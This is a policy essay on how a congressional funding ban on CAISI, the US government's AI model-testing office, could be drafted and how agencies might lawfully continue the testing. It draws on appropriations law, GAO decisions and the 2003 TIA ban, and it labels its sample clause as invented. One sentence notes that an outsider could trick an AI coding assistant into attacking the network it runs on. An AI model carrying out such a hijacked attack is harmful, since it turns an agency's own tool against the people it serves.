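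Supporters of continuing the work can argue that someone has to test dangerous models, and that agencies may have other legal authority to do it. If CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department, were closed, the NSA would still have a duty to protect military networks and would need to know if a new model could break into them. The presidential memorandum quoted by the Arms Control Association already requires security agencies to test the AI they use. The case for continuing is strongest for hacking, where a few weeks' warning may let defenders repair a flaw before attackers find it.

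Officials can easily stretch authority for one kind of test to cover another. Checking whether a model is safe to install on a Pentagon network is clearly part of the Pentagon's job, but deciding which banks and power companies may have the model first is a different kind of decision. The Center for American Progress, like Protect Democracy, argues that Trump has taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. If the testing is necessary, the administration can ask Congress to pay for it. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority.

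Critics can make a third argument, that secret continuation is worse than either an open programme or none because the government keeps the capability and loses the safeguards. When ARDA took over TIA's tools, it dropped the privacy research and the audit trails. In AI testing, the safeguards at risk include published results and a tester that has no use of its own for the model. Hickok complains that the June 2026 order ignores privacy and civil liberties, even though the NSA would gain early access to systems trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people.

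Defenders can answer that TIA's safeguards were unfinished research, and that classified work can have safeguards too. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies that receive a model to follow rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and nondisclosure. These rules protect the developer's property and the model's security, but they would not help a member of the public whom an agency harmed by misusing the model, or a company that the NSA had wrongly classed as having a dangerous one.

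The Federation of American Scientists offers a more convincing answer, because its independent assessors could work inside the classified system and catch the NSA's mistakes without publishing the tests. A secret programme could therefore keep some safeguards, provided someone paid for the assessors and gave them access.

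## How a funding ban could be written to hold

Congress could try to stop CAISI's work by putting this sentence in the Commerce Department's fiscal 2027 funding act: "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation." The clause is invented, and nobody is known to have proposed one like it. Although its wording is about as plain as a funding ban can be, much of the testing could lawfully continue.

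### Why leaving CAISI out would not be enough

Congress gives NIST most of its research money as a lump sum for a broad purpose, and the agency divides it among its programmes. If the act does not mention CAISI, NIST can still pay for it, even if the appropriations committee writes "no funds for CAISI" in the report that accompanies the bill.

The leading case on this is the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Lincoln v. Vigil*. From 1978 the Indian Health Service sent a small team on monthly visits to handicapped children in the Southwest. Congress never appropriated money for the programme by name. The Service paid for it from its yearly lump-sum appropriation and regularly reported to Congress on it. In 1985, when the programme had a caseload of 426 children, the Service stopped treating them and reassigned the staff to a national effort. Some of the children sued, and two lower courts ruled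 for them.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013, a short edition of the case for students). It held that judges cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum, provided the money goes to a purpose the law permits. Congress can restrict the agency's choice, but only in the statute itself. The Court added that an agency may face "grave political consequences" if it ignores what Congress expects.

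An agency is as free to keep a programme going as the Indian Health Service was to end one. In a 1983 decision, GAO considered a programme that committees had said in their reports should receive no money. It found that the agency could properly drop the programme but could also have funded it. In *B-193282*, an immigration agency asked which committee's recommendations on new posts it had to follow, and GAO answered that neither set was binding.

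In 2003 the Congressional Research Service called such reports binding when it described TIA's budget. This overstates the law, although agencies usually comply because the same committees decide their funding the next year. The order to close Poindexter's office was in the conferees' statement, not in section 8131, so by itself it probably had only political force, but DARPA obeyed it.

### Six ways the work could go on

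The Commerce Department could rename the office, as it has done twice already. The invented clause would be out of date on the day it passed, because the office is now called CAISSI. A new name alone would probably not defeat the ban. According to Stiff (2021), in *Regular Appropriations Acts*, a legal guide for Congress, courts read a spending clause in context and try to establish what Congress intended. They would have more trouble if NIST dissolved the office and divided its staff among three laboratories, each testing models for one kind of danger, because the office named in the clause would no longer exist.

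Congress would at least hear about such a change. Section 505 of H.R. 8845, the 2027 bill from the House Committee on Appropriations, requires 30 days' notice before an agency shifts money to rename or reorganise an office. It requires the same notice before an agency adds money or staff to an activity for which Congress has denied or restricted funds. But section 505 gives the committees no power to refuse these changes.

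The work could also move to the Energy Department, which already helps with the testing. Commerce could not send its own money along. Section 512 of the bill bars transfers to other agencies without specific authority, and GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008) explains that a transfer cannot make money available for a purpose the first agency could not lawfully pay for. Lending CAISI's staff without reimbursement would usually be unlawful too, as GAO's *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* found in a case about the health department. But the Energy Department could hire the same people and pay them from its own budget. The invented clause would not prevent this, because it covers only one of as many as 12 separate acts through which Congress funds the government each year.

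The clause works best against NIST's general funds. Because the restriction is now in the statute, NIST could not use its 2027 lump sum to run the centre. It could still let other units test AI models. It could also run the centre on any research money still available from earlier acts, because the clause applies only to "this Act".

Paid work for another department is the hardest case. The Economy Act of 1932 lets one federal agency buy goods or services from another. The buyer must have money it may lawfully spend for that purpose. It must also decide that the order is in the government's interest and that no private company could do the job as cheaply or conveniently. The seller must be able to do the work.

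Suppose the Pentagon offers CAISI $5 million to test a model that it wants to install on military networks. The Pentagon may test software it plans to use, and its money comes from the defence act, so the clause does not affect the payment. GAO warns that the Economy Act is not a way to avoid legislative restrictions. In 2005, for example, a federal court found that the agency that insures bank deposits had broken the Act by paying another regulator to bring claims it could not bring itself. But that case involved a restriction on the buyer, whereas the clause would restrict CAISI, the seller.

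An agency selling work under the Economy Act must be free of any legal bar to doing it. CAISI could argue that it was, since the clause restricts Commerce's money but doesn't forbid anyone to test models. If the Pentagon paid after the work was done, NIST would have to cover the salaries until then, which the clause forbids. If the Pentagon paid the full cost in advance, as the Act also allows, CAISI might survive. It would still have to last until the first order arrived, because GAO has ruled that an agency must exist before it can do Economy Act work. The Pentagon would also have to explain why a commercial testing company could not do the job just as well.

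The clause would not affect a secret programme at the NSA, because that programme would be outside CAISI and funded by other money. A classified CAISI project funded by the Commerce act would still break the ban, although few people would be able to tell.

The last possibility is an outside evaluator that AI companies pay. No funding ban can stop this, because a ban controls only federal money, but it could limit help from government staff. If a NIST employee spent a week designing tests for the evaluator, Commerce would be paying for that week. GAO counted staff time when it added up the cost of the White House science office's meetings with China in 2011.

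The companies could not keep CAISI open by paying it directly. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, requires agencies to give the Treasury the money they receive for the government, so that they continue to depend on Congress. An agency needs special permission to keep its fees. H.R. 8845 lets the Patent and Trademark Office keep about $5.2 billion, but its paragraphs on NIST contain nothing similar.

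### Tightening the clause

The only thing the simple clause reliably prevents is NIST using its 2027 money to run an office that people would recognise as CAISI. A drafter could add seven things, which the table compares with section 8131, the 2003 ban on TIA.

| Addition | Did section 8131 have it? |
|---|---|
| A definition of the banned activity | Partly. It covered TIA's components but did not define the activity |
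| A successor clause | Yes, but with no test of what counts as a successor |
| Coverage of money from all acts | Yes, but not of money from later years |
| Limits on transfers | No. The House had proposed some |
| A public description of any exception | Only a short phrase. The rest was in the classified annex |
| A report by an inspector general or GAO | No |
| An end date | No. The ban lapsed by default |

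Section 8131 was much harder to evade than the invented clause. It was weakest on provisions that would have helped outsiders find out what the exception allowed and whether agencies followed it.

### Banning the activity as well as the office

A drafter could extend the ban to "any test of whether an AI model can help a person attack computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon". NIST could not avoid this ban by renaming the programme or dividing its staff among laboratories. If the ban covered money appropriated by any act, it would also stop the NSA's tests.

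This is the most effective addition, but it has by far the biggest drawback, because it would forbid some of the tests agencies run before they install software. A Pentagon office that wants an AI coding assistant should test whether an outsider could trick the assistant into attacking the Pentagon's own network, and the broad wording would forbid that test. It could also conflict with section 514 of H.R. 8845, which bars the Commerce and Justice Departments and two science agencies from buying important computer systems until they have assessed the risk of espionage or sabotage. If such a system contained an AI model, the act would require an assessment but forbid one of the obvious ways to carry it out.

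Congress could exempt tests of software that an agency is thinking of buying. That would protect ordinary security work, but the NSA could also use the exemption to avoid the ban. The agency wants access to all the models, so it could describe almost any test as a check on a tool it might use.

Bans on an activity work better when Congress can describe the activity exactly. Section 534 of H.R. 8845 stops every federal agency from paying staff to require export licences for certain gun parts sent to Canada. It identifies the parts by a list in the regulations as they stood on 1 April 2005 and applies only to sales of up to $500. No comparable list of dangerous AI abilities exists, and one written this year might be out of date next year.

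A better ban would prohibit agencies from testing unreleased models under agreements with their developers, instead of covering a whole subject. That testing is the part of CAISI's work that looks least like ordinary software security. The Pentagon could still test any product on the market. The ban would not cover CAISI's work on released models, such as its reports on DeepSeek, but it would block much less work that Congress did not intend to stop.

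### Successors and other people's money

A successor clause would cover a renamed programme and most reorganisations inside NIST. Congress should define what makes a programme a successor, which it did not do in 2003. The clause could, for instance, cover any programme that does the same kind of testing and has taken over most of CAISI's staff, its agreements with developers or its test questions. The ban would then not apply to a new team that started from scratch.

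Such a ban may also lead cautious officials to avoid lawful work that resembles what it prohibits. NIST's lawyers might wonder, for example, whether its new programme for comparing AI models in genomics and other fields was a successor to CAISI. Similar caution seems to have led ARDA's staff to turn down TIA's privacy software.

To reach the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the NSA, the clause would have to cover money in "this or any other Act". In a 1986 decision that Stiff cites, the GAO found that "this Act or any other Act" extended a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons to other money available that year. It is less clear whether those words also cover money remaining from previous years, so the clause should mention earlier acts too. Section 505 of H.R. 8845 does this for its own purposes, although the version the committee approved refers to money available "in fiscal year 2026",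 apparently a leftover from the year before.

A ban covering all acts would meet more opposition, because a different subcommittee drafts each of the 12 spending bills. The members who fund defence would object if the Commerce bill controlled what the Pentagon could test. They might agree only in return for an exception, which is roughly how section 8131 got one.

### Limits on transfers

Existing rules make it hard to move Commerce's money to another agency, but they do less to stop software, test questions and equipment from being moved. Computers that a federal office no longer needs count as surplus only if no other agency wants them. The House's 2003 proposal on TIA, printed in the Congressional Record, would have required a new law before an agency could transfer a finished component. A similar provision for AI evaluation programmes should also cover unfinished tests.

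Such a rule could delay urgent help. If CAISI had written a test that revealed a flaw in software used in power stations, it could not give the test to the government's cybersecurity agency until Congress passed a law. An exemption for warnings about specific flaws would prevent most of these delays.

Letting the appropriations committees approve each transfer would be quicker, but it raises a constitutional problem. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can bind an agency only by passing a law, and a committee's approval is not a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* describes how agencies still ask committees for approval before moving some kinds of money, despite the executive branch's objections. A drafter who wants a rule that binds a hostile administration should require either advance notice or a new law.

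### A public exception and an outside check

Congress would probably have to make some exception for national security. In 2003 it put the details of the exception in the classified annex, which President Bush then called advisory. Stiff gives reasons to doubt Bush's view. A document that Congress has not voted on can have legal force if an act clearly adopts it and it already exists when the act becomes law. GAO and the Justice Department both accept this, and an English court applied the same idea in 1607 when it upheld a will that left people rents described only in other papers. Section 8131 used the phrase "as described in", and it is still debatable whether that was clear enough to adopt the annex.

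A public description would make that argument less important. The clause could exempt "tests by the National Security Agency of models that it plans to use on military networks" and allow an annex to narrow the exception but not widen it. An agency could then not stretch the exception to cover other work, such as deciding which companies get early access to a new model. Foreign governments would learn a little about what the NSA tests, but officials have already said more than this in public.

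Congress could also require a description of each use of the exception. The ban on dealings with China that Frank Wolf wrote in 2011 survives in H.R. 8845 as section 526, with an exception added. NASA or the White House science office may go ahead with an activity if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not knowingly involve officials tied to human rights abuses. It must send the certificate to the appropriations committees and the FBI 30 days beforehand, with the purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time. For AI the waiting period would have to be shorter, because an agency that waited until it had a covered model to give notice could lose its whole 30 days of early access.

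Members of Congress would still need someone to check whether the agencies were telling the truth. They could require an inspector general or GAO to compare the contracts with the exception each year and publish at least whether the work complied, and give the reviewer a right to read the annex. The requirement has to be in the act itself. In 2013 Congress gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and the instruction to report the results was in the explanatory statement. Campaigners later sued because they thought the report had left out evidence. The court found that the act did not require the FBI to submit the report.

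Auditors can be good at following money between agencies. GAO's *Expired Funds and Interagency Agreements between GovWorks and the Department of Defense* (2007) traced Pentagon funds "parked" at GovWorks, an office that signed contracts for other agencies. GAO told the Pentagon to charge four contracts to its 2005 money and to report a violation if too little of that money remained. An audit of secret AI testing would cost more, because it would need cleared staff who also understood the tests, and it would usually come after the money had been spent. Still, a similar audit of TIA would have given Wyden somewhere to send his questions about the programme.

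### How long the ban should last

The invented clause would lapse, as the TIA ban did, unless Congress added a word such as "hereafter". Congress once used "hereinafter" instead, in a clause that barred the Commerce Department from issuing permits to tuna boats that worked with spotter planes. According to Stiff, a court held that "hereinafter" referred only to the rest of that act, so the ban was temporary.

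A one-year ban on AI testing would be easy to undo if Congress had made a mistake, but its supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew it every year. The China ban has lasted for years, which suggests they might succeed. A permanent ban would not need renewing, but it could still be in force when the models and the reasons for testing them had changed completely. A fixed term of perhaps three years, with the auditor's report due six months before the end, would give Congress time to see how the ban had worked.

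Even a permanent ban on funding would not repeal a law that established CAISI. Courts presume very strongly that spending acts leave other laws unchanged. If Obernolte's bill passed before the ban, CAISI would still exist in law but have no money, like the Office of Technology Assessment since 1995.

Limits on the use of any exempted tools should last longer than the ban. Under section 8131, they lapsed when the exempted programme's funding ended. Congress could instead make the limits apply for as long as any agency keeps the tools. Agencies would then have to track every copy, which would be difficult for a set of AI test questions that fits in a single file.
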